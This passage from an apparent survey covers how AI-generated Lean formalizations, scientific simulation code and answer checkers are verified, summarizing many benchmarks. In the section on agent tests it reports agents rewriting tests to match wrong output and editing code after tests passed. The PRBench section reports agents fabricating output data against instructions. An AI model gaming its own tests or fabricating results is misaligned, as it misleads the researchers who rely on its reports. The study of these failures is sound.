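A program can detect an empty file or a `sorry`, but a Lean theorem that leaves out half of the original statement looks like any other theorem. Someone has to read the original to notice the omission.

Porto later tested the system on ten papers with the model Qwen 3.7-max. Seven translations compiled, and four of those were faithful. All four came from papers Porto had also used to choose the model. The three unfaithful ones came from other papers, which tended to have longer theorems. The sample is much too small to give an error rate.

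### The newest models

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same textbook statements, in a single pass and without tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable. Using GPT-5.2 alone had made little difference for the earlier systems.

| | Compiled | Accepted by GPT-5.2 | Compiled but rejected | Rejections classed as translation errors |
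|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 29 | 3 |

In a single pass, GPT-5.2 itself had 21% accepted. The new models also did much better than the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools.

The last column comes from a two-stage review. Claude Opus 5.5 classified each rejection, using Lean to test doubtful definitions, and then GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. Of the 54 rejections, the review attributed 4 to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to false or unclear textbook statements, and 7 to both a judge mistake and a problem with the textbook statement. The same review classified 132 of 145 rejections from the seven earlier single-pass systems as translation errors.

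Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, which is a weakness, and it found only 47 of 57 errors in a set of 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations of the same statement that Lean proved equivalent. In one case, it gave a grade of 10 to one model's translation and 2 to an essentially identical one from the other model.

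A judge can become less useful as the models it grades improve, even if the judge itself doesn't change. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, f the share of right ones that the judge falsely rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it falsely accepts. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose f and m are both 10% and 1,000 translations compile. If 300 of them are wrong, the judge rejects 270 wrong ones and 70 right ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 wrong ones and 99 right ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct.

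The gap between compiling and acceptance was therefore a fair measure of mistranslation for the GPT-5.2 agent, but it is a poor one for the two newer models, because their most common known failure is code that does not compile. GPT-6 Astra had 13 statements that didn't compile and 1 known mistranslation, and Opus had 9 and 3. The agent, by contrast, had 29 statements that didn't compile and 54 confirmed mistranslations.

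The true number of mistranslations could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 189 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from each model. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. None of the statements are at research level. It still seems clear that figures from early 2026 greatly overstate how often the best models mistranslate ordinary textbook mathematics.

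The clearest remaining error is subtle. Opus had to state a formula for the number of commutative groups with n elements, counting groups with the same structure as one. It counted the possible multiplications on `Fin n`, Lean's standard set of n elements. But `Fin n` already has its own multiplication, and Lean used that one whenever it compared two groups. All the groups therefore looked the same, so the count was always 1, although the right answer for n = 4 is 2.

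### Other tests of meaning

There is less evidence on more advanced mathematics. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's Lean statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. They call the system state-of-the-art but don't name it, so the figure can't show how current models perform.

They also built a test set of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with a deliberate error such as a missing condition or reversed quantifiers. They compared ways of finding the errors, setting each to raise a false alarm on about 3% of the faithful statements:

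| Method | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Check whether the statement compiles | 11% |
| Check whether software can prove it | 41% |
| Ask a language model whether it is faithful | 63% |
| Test what follows from it and what implies it | 90% |

(The paper's abstract gives the 41% for compiling, but its results give it for proving.)

In the last method, which is their own, a model writes some statements that should follow from the original theorem and others that should imply it, and Lean tests whether the translation has the same relationships to them. In one example, the original theorem was that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, meaning roughly that how close two inputs must be to give close outputs doesn't depend on where they are in the interval. The translation had dropped the word "closed". Testing the function 1/x on the interval from 0 to 1 without its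 endpoints exposed the error, because the function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

Fixed rules generated most of the errors in the test set, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to find. On 384 statements that a model had translated, the new method agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other (κ = 0.77 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model acting as judge agreed with experts less well (κ = 0.58). The new method can miss a translation that uses a different definition but has the same tested consequences.

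A pipeline can also use a faithfulness score to decide when to trust Lean's result. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first wrong step in a written proof. It splits the proof into small steps, translates suspicious ones into Lean, and has a model score how well each translation preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning. Lean's result counts as evidence only if the translation scores well. With GPT-5.4, the system found the first error, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly.

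Both the score and splitting the proof contribute to the gain. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, Lean may confirm that c follows from a even though the step from a to b is wrong. Such a check would be faithful to the proof's conclusion but would miss the mistake.

The task is harder when the model has to decide what to state. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents Python programs and asked them to translate the programs into Lean, state theorems about what the programs do, and prove those theorems. The agents could run Lean and revise their files. Every file from Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) compiled, but their theorems scored at most 0.105 out of 1 for equivalence with human-curated reference theorems, and no system scored above 0.156.

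An agent can prove true theorems and still score low. For a sorting program, it might prove that the output is as long as the input, which would also hold for a program that returns the list unsorted. It might also prove something useful that the reference doesn't include. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the scores by comparing the theorems, without any proof of equivalence. In a separate test, another model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings, so the scores are only a rough measure. They still show that an agent's files can all pass Lean's checks while leaving out most of what the reference states.

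### Checking the statements of new proofs

When an AI has just proved a theorem, there is no reference translation to compare its Lean version with. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and released Lean versions with their papers. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news article. The article notes that Lean verified every step in Anthropic's version, but that people still have to check whether the theorem in the Lean files matches the paper's, including its conditions and definitions. Anthropic stated in its repository at the time of release that no human mathematician had yet checked the proof.

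That month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers. This proof also came with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson, who co-formulated the conjecture, wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Their reading gives good reason to trust the theorem in the paper even if the Lean statement contains a mistake, but it doesn't by itself establish that the Lean statement matches the paper's.

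Comparing the statements takes much less work than checking the proof, because a reader can skip everything except the final theorem and the definitions it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main Lean theorems, with the file and axioms for each, so a reader can compare twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages. The release is marked "agent-reviewed", which means that AI agents had done the reviewing so far.

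The definitions can take far longer to check than the theorem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to formalize a cryptography paper. The formalization took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of that work went into the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. According to Succinct, a theorem of a few lines isn't much trouble, but a person may have to read a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol.

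Sometimes a Lean proof establishes a different theorem from the one announced. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Anthropic's paper states that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Such a comparison is useful, but a copy of the model that wrote the proof may well misread a definition in the same way.

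The safest method is to settle the Lean statement before anyone has a proof. In July 2026, after an AI model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, people formalized the counterexample within hours in Lean and in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Porto describes how they worked from a statement of the conjecture registered beforehand, so nobody could adjust it to fit the result.

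Software can then confirm that a proof proves the agreed statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of that theorem in just under two weeks. A program called a comparator confirmed that the theorem they proved matches the statement already in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems also uses a comparator to check solutions automatically, while new problem statements go through careful review. A comparator can't check whether the agreed statement expresses the intended mathematics, and some published Lean benchmarks contain faulty statements.

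## Simulation and numerical code in science

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but a simulation's output is only approximate even when the code has no mistakes. Most simulations solve differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or speed change over space and time. The program divides space and time into small steps and calculates an approximate value at each one. Two correct programs that use different steps will give slightly different results, so anyone comparing them has to decide how large a difference to allow.

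This script simulates a weight bouncing on a spring for ten seconds, without friction:

```python
x, v, dt = 1.0, 0.0, 0.01          # position, speed, time step
for step in range(1000):
    x, v = x + dt * v, v - dt * x
print(round((x*x + v*v) ** 0.5, 3))   # 1.051
```

The last line prints the size of the swing, which should still be 1. The 5% error comes entirely from the step size. Halving the step reduces the error to 2.5%, and even shorter steps bring the result as close to 1 as needed. Engineers routinely use this kind of convergence test, but it doesn't reveal a wrong equation. If the script made the spring too stiff, shorter steps would still bring the result closer to the correct answer for that stiffer spring.

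Scientific code also depends on conventions that people rarely spell out, such as which direction is positive or whether a mass is in grams or kilograms. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a researcher with no background in the subject who used GPT and Claude models to simulate graphene growing in a furnace. A Claude model entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams. A GPT model had gas entering the furnace at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and nobody noticed for another 13 prompts. Both models also used a transport equation that holds only at constant density, although the gas density varied about fourfold. The simulation converged and showed methane running out along the tube, as it would in a real reaction. In another case, graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, and the model gave physical arguments for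 its results through three revisions. This was a single project, so it can't be used to estimate error rates.

A small mistake can be harder to find than a large one. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of simulating moving atoms with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. Changing the step to 1 does no harm and changing it to 10 crashes the simulation, but changing it to 3 corrupts the results without an error message.

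Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often code runs but describes the wrong problem. They gave three models 220 requests for MOOSE, the simulation software that the graphene researcher used, and allowed one attempt at each. They compared the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions in each file with an expert's version. Of the files that ran, 41–60% described a different problem. Among files whose solutions the researchers could compare, 56 of the 63 with such a difference were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 without one. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, 68% of the files that ran were wrong, but the researchers had turned its reasoning off, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model can perform.

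### Finite element programs

The best evidence on current models comes from a set of 17 engineering tasks by Hamdi and colleagues, from November 2026. All of them involve finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. The method divides an object into small pieces, such as triangles or bricks, and describes the movement within each piece with simple formulas called shape functions. It then solves one large system of equations for all the pieces together.

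Each task asks for one Python function, and a long description specifies the physics, the numerical method and the format of the output. For example, one task asks for a mesh of triangles covering a disc, and another for the stress in a metal bar that stays deformed after stretching. A function counts as right only if its output agrees with that of a reference program on every test input. Fifteen models tried each task five times in a single pass. These are nine of them:

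| Model | Right programs | Pass^3 | Right tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 68.8% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 71.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 71.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 65.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 52.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 38.8% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 47.1% | 34.7% |
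| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 14.1% | 36.5% |

The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one of the disc tasks all five times, but only 4 of 75 attempts produced the right shape functions for the Specht triangle, a finite element used to model thin plates. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each produced two of those four correct answers.

The same functions account for most of the failures on another problem, the bending of a thin plate. The reference program uses five helper functions, one of which calculates the Specht shape functions. When the prompt supplied all five helpers, 73 of 75 attempts succeeded. With only the Specht helper, 53 succeeded, and with none, 6 did. A developer could therefore have prevented most of the failures by giving the models one trusted function.

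The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on writing tests. Each model was given a description of something to check and wrote a test for it, which the researchers ran on the reference program and on versions with known faults. A test counted as correct only if it passed the reference program and failed every faulty version. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote more correct programs than any other model, but only 49.9% of its tests were correct, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. On plate bending, none of Fable's tests were correct, while Astra scored 65–75%. The score doesn't show whether tests more often rejected correct code or accepted faulty code, which matters when choosing a model to check programs.

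The researchers also ran six models in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote, lets a model run Python and then submit a program. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, adds access to files, a command line and a web browser.

| Model | Pass@3, single pass | Pass@3, SimpleAgent | Pass^3, single pass | Pass^3, SimpleAgent | Pass^3, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
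| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 85.3% | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 80.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% | 85.3% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 80.0% | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |

With SimpleAgent, every model became more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2 became no more consistent. Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one correct program in three attempts 96.5% of the time, but all three were correct only 77.1% of the time. An engineer who runs Claude Opus 5 only once would therefore still get a wrong program fairly often.

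A harness can also make results worse. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single-pass attempts, but in OpenHands it used up its token budget all five times without submitting anything. Overall, 83 of 510 OpenHands runs hit a token or time limit, compared with 9 of 510 SimpleAgent runs. The model seems to matter at least as much as the harness, since Claude Fable 5.1 was more consistent in a single pass (79.4%) than any of these six models in either harness.

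### Why the agents' own tests passed

The 249 wrong programs mentioned earlier were 27% of the 926 that agents submitted in the two harnesses. In every case, the agent had tested its code in some way. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the reasons why this testing failed into six types:

| What went wrong | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
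| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 checked that a matrix was symmetric and that an object could move without stretching, but its program failed on a distorted shape |
| The code and the test shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results |
| The agent changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
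| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave a negative value for a quantity that can only grow from zero |
| The test was too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The first two problems occurred together in 55% of the cases. A cube is a poor test because many terms in the formulas are zero or constant for it, so a mistake in one of them may have no effect. Symmetry is also weak evidence, since a wrong formula can easily produce a symmetric matrix. Such checks do find some errors, but the agents wrongly treated passing them as proof that the numbers were right.

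More tests of the same kind don't help when the code and the test share an error. If a model has misunderstood a parameter, for example, it will calculate the wrong expected result for every test, and its code will pass because it produces the same wrong result.

Changing the code after testing is much easier to prevent, because a harness could rerun the tests on the submitted program. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which allowed a submission whenever the last piece of code had run without crashing, even if the agent then submitted a different version.

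The percentages are approximate because language models labelled the cases. Three models labelled each of the 249 cases and agreed on every label in 104 of them. GPT-6 Astra decided the labels for the other 145.

### A separate tester

To make the tests more independent, Hamdi and colleagues tried dividing the work between two agents. A coder writes the program, and a tester writes tests from the task description. The tester can run the program but can't see its source code. After each version, the coder receives written comments and the names of the failed tests. The tester keeps its tests for the next version, and only the tester can submit the result.

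With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%. In one of the reversed runs, Fable's first program, for a rubber-like material, matched a known exact solution for uniform stretching to about 10 decimal places but failed 7 of Astra's 15 tests, which used other loads and meshes. Fable corrected one formula, and 4 tests still failed. Astra then moved the whole edge of the object by the same distance, which should have moved the interior equally but didn't. This result helped Fable find a wrong derivative in its shape functions, and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's final tests and the researchers' own evaluation.

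The researchers call this trial exploratory. Neither Fable nor Astra worked alone in SimpleAgent, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from having a second agent and how much from being able to run code. The order of the roles may not matter, since one order produced 79 correct programs out of 85 and the other produced 75. The better pair had Fable as tester, which is a little surprising because far fewer of its single-pass tests than Astra's had been correct. Comments and repeated rounds may make up for a weak first set of tests.

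Of the 16 wrong programs that the two pairs still submitted, 15 were for the Specht shape functions or for plate bending without helper functions. A second model seems to help little when neither model can reliably work out the required formula.

### Solvers for quantum computers

Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, tested older models on programs that use quantum computing methods to solve scientific problems. A model wrote a program, the researchers' software ran it, and a conventional solver supplied the reference answer. If the two answers differed by more than a set tolerance, the model received its output or error message and tried again, up to ten times in total. Five models tried four versions of each problem, with ten runs per version. The table gives the average success rate over all five models:

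| Problem | First attempt | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCut (dividing a network in two) | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Transverse-field Ising model (a simple magnet) | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model (a simplified theory of particles) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Fermi–Hubbard model (interacting electrons in a solid) | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

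Most of the improvement came within the first five attempts. The two problems at the top translate fairly directly into quantum form, so once a model had fixed its library calls, the program was often right. The others need more complicated transformations, and revision helped much less.

The kind of failure also depended on the model. About 73% of the failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 were not valid code, mostly because the model mixed English explanations into its programs. Fewer than 5% ran and gave a wrong number. GPT-5.2, the best of the five, almost never wrote invalid code. About 36% of its failed attempts gave a wrong number and 44% ran out of time, mainly on the Fermi–Hubbard model.

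Baresi and colleagues conclude that errors shift from crashes to wrong science as models improve. On the hydrogen molecule, wrong numbers accounted for 87% of the 712 failures of Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, and 91% of GPT-5.2's 43 failures. This comparison fits their conclusion, but shares of failures exaggerate the change, as they did for the two made-up pipelines.

In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model the correct number after a failed attempt. This made no significant difference, so they suggest that developers could reach a correct program in a few rounds without a reference answer. That seems too optimistic, because in both versions the software used the reference answer to decide whether the model had to continue. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop.

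### Errors that only expert code revealed

Lattice quantum chromodynamics calculates the properties of particles such as protons from the theory of the force between quarks, using a grid of points in space and time. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses GPT-5.4 to turn a physicist's request into a program for such a calculation. An ordinary program, rather than GPT-5.4, generated the formulas that pair up the quarks, because one wrong sign or index in them gives a plausible result for the wrong quantity. A physicist could review the plan before the model wrote any code.

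The researchers tested the agent on 70 calculations that experts had also coded by hand. All 70 of the agent's programs ran. Of these, 63 matched the expert version to about 12 decimal places, and 3 differed only in overall sign. The other 4 were wrong, although they had passed the automatic code checks and a test run.

All four failures were in the most complicated group of tasks, which involves particles made of three quarks. The agent matched the expert code in 10 of these 15 tasks. The three sign differences come from conventions, so whether they count as errors depends on what a physicist does with the result. An overall sign may not matter for one measurement, but it would make the sum of two results with opposite conventions wrong.

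When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5.4, 56 programs matched, 3 had the wrong sign, and 11 failed in some other way. It did better than GPT-5.4 on the three-quark tasks (13 of 15) but worse on similar calculations for two-quark particles, mainly because it assigned the wrong types of quark. The program that generated the formulas couldn't prevent this, because it took the quark types from the model as input.

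The agent took 4 to 11 minutes on tasks that take experts one to eight hours. But finding the four wrong programs required comparing them with the experts' code, so the agent saves less time when nobody has done the calculation before. When the researchers used the agent for a new kind of measurement, they wrote a second program independently to check the result.

### Reproducing physics papers

In other tests, the model has to work out the method from a published paper. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the numerical results. A grading agent compared the agents' work with reproductions by experts. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex did best, scoring 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code and 21% for its data. Its overall score, which gives the data the most weight, was 34%. No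 agent scored above 90% in every category on any paper.

These scores are averages that include partial credit, so 34% doesn't mean the agents reproduced a third of the papers. The gap between 78% and 21% is more informative, because it shows that the agents could often describe the right equations but made mistakes turning them into code.

Many of these mistakes produced no error message. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a short laser pulse from its frequencies, and it left out a call to `fftshift`, a function that reorders an array. This script makes a similar mistake:

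```python
import numpy as np

t = np.arange(-512, 512)                     # time in femtoseconds
f = np.fft.fftfreq(1024)
pulse = np.abs(np.fft.ifft(np.exp(-(60 * f)**2)))
print(t[pulse.argmax()])                     # -512
print(t[np.fft.fftshift(pulse).argmax()])    # 0
```

The pulse should peak at time 0. NumPy puts time 0 at the start of the array, but the list `t` has it in the middle, so the first result places the peak at −512. In the agent's version, the pulse moved to −500 femtoseconds, leaving almost nothing in the period the paper shows. A plot would have made this obvious, but the agents seldom worked backward from a strange result to its cause.

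Other mistakes produced more plausible results. In a task on atoms in a strong laser field, an agent reversed the condition for an electron to escape and so excluded the most important cases. In a nuclear physics task, it replaced a set of linked equations with a simpler one. The total binding energies were fairly accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was 0.5 million. Someone who checked only the total would probably have accepted the program.

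Agents also mixed up conventions. One paper used k for the strength of the force between quarks. The agent had switched to a more modern form of the equations and mistook the paper's k for κ, a different quantity in that form.

Some agents sometimes made up data when a simulation crashed or ran too slowly. They wrote output files from simple fitted curves or fixed values, although their instructions forbade this. In one task, the simulation code looked nearly complete, but the scripts that produced the figures never used its results.

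*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer models on 56 research projects without giving them the original papers. The best combination of model and settings passed 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts concluded that its main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than errors in running code. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because in *FrontierPhysics* the agent also had to choose a method and write a paper, and it could fail because of the paper even if all its numbers were right.

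### An omission copied from a paper

An agent can also follow a paper too closely. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a published model to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. Radiation creates defects in a material, and these trap tritium. When the material heats up, the defects heal and release the tritium.

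The agent's equation for trapped tritium left out the term for defect healing, a point on which the original paper was ambiguous. The simulation therefore overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped and barely responded to healing. Automatic checks alone did not catch the mistake, and the researchers found it through human review and extensive testing.

A second program written from the same paper might well have had the same gap. Knowledge of how the material should behave exposed this one. Comparing the output with measurements can also help, but only if the model doesn't have too many adjustable values. The researchers later fitted several values to the experiment, which reduced the corrected model's error from 23.1% to 9.2%. If they had done this before finding the missing term, the fit might have hidden part of the problem.

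The measurements can also be wrong. In a second project, Codex with GPT-5.4 had to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some and invented others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers eventually read the graph by hand.

Models are getting better at finding wrong physics by reading code. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, took 32 programs for standard equations, such as those for heat and waves, and made a faulty copy of each, for example by reversing a sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash told valid programs from faulty ones 93% of the time without running them, and running them raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the older Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a program, its explanation missed every actual fault 31% of the time.

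The missing tritium term would probably be harder to find than the faults planted in that experiment. Those faults were in standard textbook equations, and they made the results grow without limit, oscillate or turn into invalid numbers. The tritium simulation produced a plausible curve, and a model that compared its code with the published equations might not have found anything missing.

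## Programs that check answers

A checker has to accept every right answer, including those its author never thought of, and reject every wrong one, while a program that solves a problem only has to find one right answer. Checking is easy if the program can compare the answer with a stored number, and harder if many different answers are right.

For example, one problem asks for a 10 × 10 matrix with zeros on its diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3. (The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others.) The matrix with (i − j)² in row i and column j is one answer, but there are infinitely many. This program can check them:

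```python
from sympy import Matrix

def check(M, n=10):
    return (M.shape == (n, n)
            and all(M[i, i] == 0 for i in range(n))
            and all(M[i, j] > 0 for i in range(n) for j in range(n) if i != j)
            and M.rank() <= 3)

print(check(Matrix(10, 10, lambda i, j: (i - j)**2)))    # True
print(check(Matrix(10, 10, lambda i, j: int(i != j))))   # False
```

The second matrix has a 1 everywhere off the diagonal, and its rank is 10. Omitting one condition would break this checker. Without `if i != j`, it would require the diagonal to be both zero and positive, so it would reject every matrix. Without the condition on the rank, it would accept the second matrix. Even the correct version is unreliable for rounded decimals, because rounding usually raises the rank.

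The problem is one of 121 olympiad-level problems in *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can construct such objects. The researchers wrote the checkers themselves. For each problem they also wrote tests for the checker and a program that produces right answers, and a second person reviewed the result. In September 2025 they still had to drop five problems and correct the checkers for another five (about 4% of the total).

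A correct checker can also cover only part of a problem. One olympiad problem is to find the smallest possible value of a quantity in an n × n grid. Balunović and colleagues' checker tests whether a grid reaches the minimum, 2n(n − 1) + 1, but not whether the model can prove that no grid has a smaller value.

Models can also write programs to check their own answers, as in *ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where they check word problems by working backward. In one problem, Kyle pays $19.50 for a book after a 25% discount, and the model must find the original price. The checking program subtracts 25% from the proposed answer and tests whether the result is 19.50, so it accepts 26. The check uses different arithmetic from the solution, so it is unlikely to repeat a slip in the solution, but a misreading of the question could affect both.

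The model writes the checking program without looking at its answer, then works through the program's steps itself instead of running it in Python. If the check fails, either the answer or the checking program may be wrong, so the model reconsiders both. It drafts a new answer, compares it with the old one, and solves the problem again using what it learned from the differences. It also revises the checking program for the next round.

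With up to three rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 44.2% on 500 MATH problems. GPT-4o gained 0.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.8 on the MATH problems. Most of the other self-correction methods that Song and colleagues tried made GPT-3.5 worse at mathematics or helped very little.

Revising the checking program helped less than guarding against its mistakes. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 0.8 points lower when it could not revise the program, and 4.7 points lower when it could not compare the two answers and solve the problem again. Of the right answers that failed the check, it changed 35% to wrong ones without that step and 15% with it. Letting Python do the difficult arithmetic added only 0.4 points on MATH for GPT-3.5 (two problems) and 1.2 points for GPT-4o (six problems). Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence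 of how well current models would write such programs.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

A much simpler checker can still be useful if it doesn't try to judge the whole answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) presents software that looks for equations in a model's reasoning as the model writes it. SymPy substitutes sample values for the variables and compares the two sides. If they differ, the software deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a sentence, worded as if the model wrote it, that points out the mismatch and suggests redoing the step. It does this at most three times per problem.

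No model writes any code here, so the same short, fixed program checks every problem. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The researchers tested three small open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each:

| | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
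| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The software found a false equation in 22–72% of the answers that models got wrong without it, depending on the model. When it intervened, 21–51% of those answers became correct. Accuracy didn't change measurably on answers with no flagged equation, which is good evidence that the interventions caused the gain. Qwen3-30B gained most on problems that it solved in some attempts but not others, which makes sense because the software supplies no new method.

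Many of the flagged answers were still right. Without the checks, Qwen3-30B answered 37.6% of problems wrong, but more than half of its answers contained an equation that failed a check, so at least 15% of its answers were right despite a failed equation. The model may have corrected the error later, or the check may have been mistaken. For example, √(4x²) = 2x is true in a problem where x is positive, but the software checks the equation without that condition and may try a negative value.

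For the same reason, it can't detect when a true equation answers the wrong question, as 4! = 24 does in the earlier problem about the letters of NINE.

### Checkers for agent tasks

The most detailed results on model-written checkers come from agent tasks, such as changing an order or repairing software, not from mathematics. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gave 19 models 222 such tasks. Each model received the same instructions and environment as a model doing the task would, and wrote a program to judge whether someone else had done it properly.

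The researchers then ran each checker on solutions that the model had never seen, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 were right. They included one reference solution per task, as well as versions with harmless changes and versions that reached the goal in another way. Another 2,629 contained ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a wrong value, and 798 were deliberate attempts to deceive a checker. These are nine of the models, all in the same harness:

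| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6% | 82.6% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
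| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The first two columns are the true positive and true negative rates, averaged over tasks. The last column is the researchers' main score, which is 0 for a checker that always gives the same verdict and 100 for a perfect one.

Across all 19 models, true positive rates ran from 21.1% to 70.2% and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The difference depended heavily on the kind of task, though:

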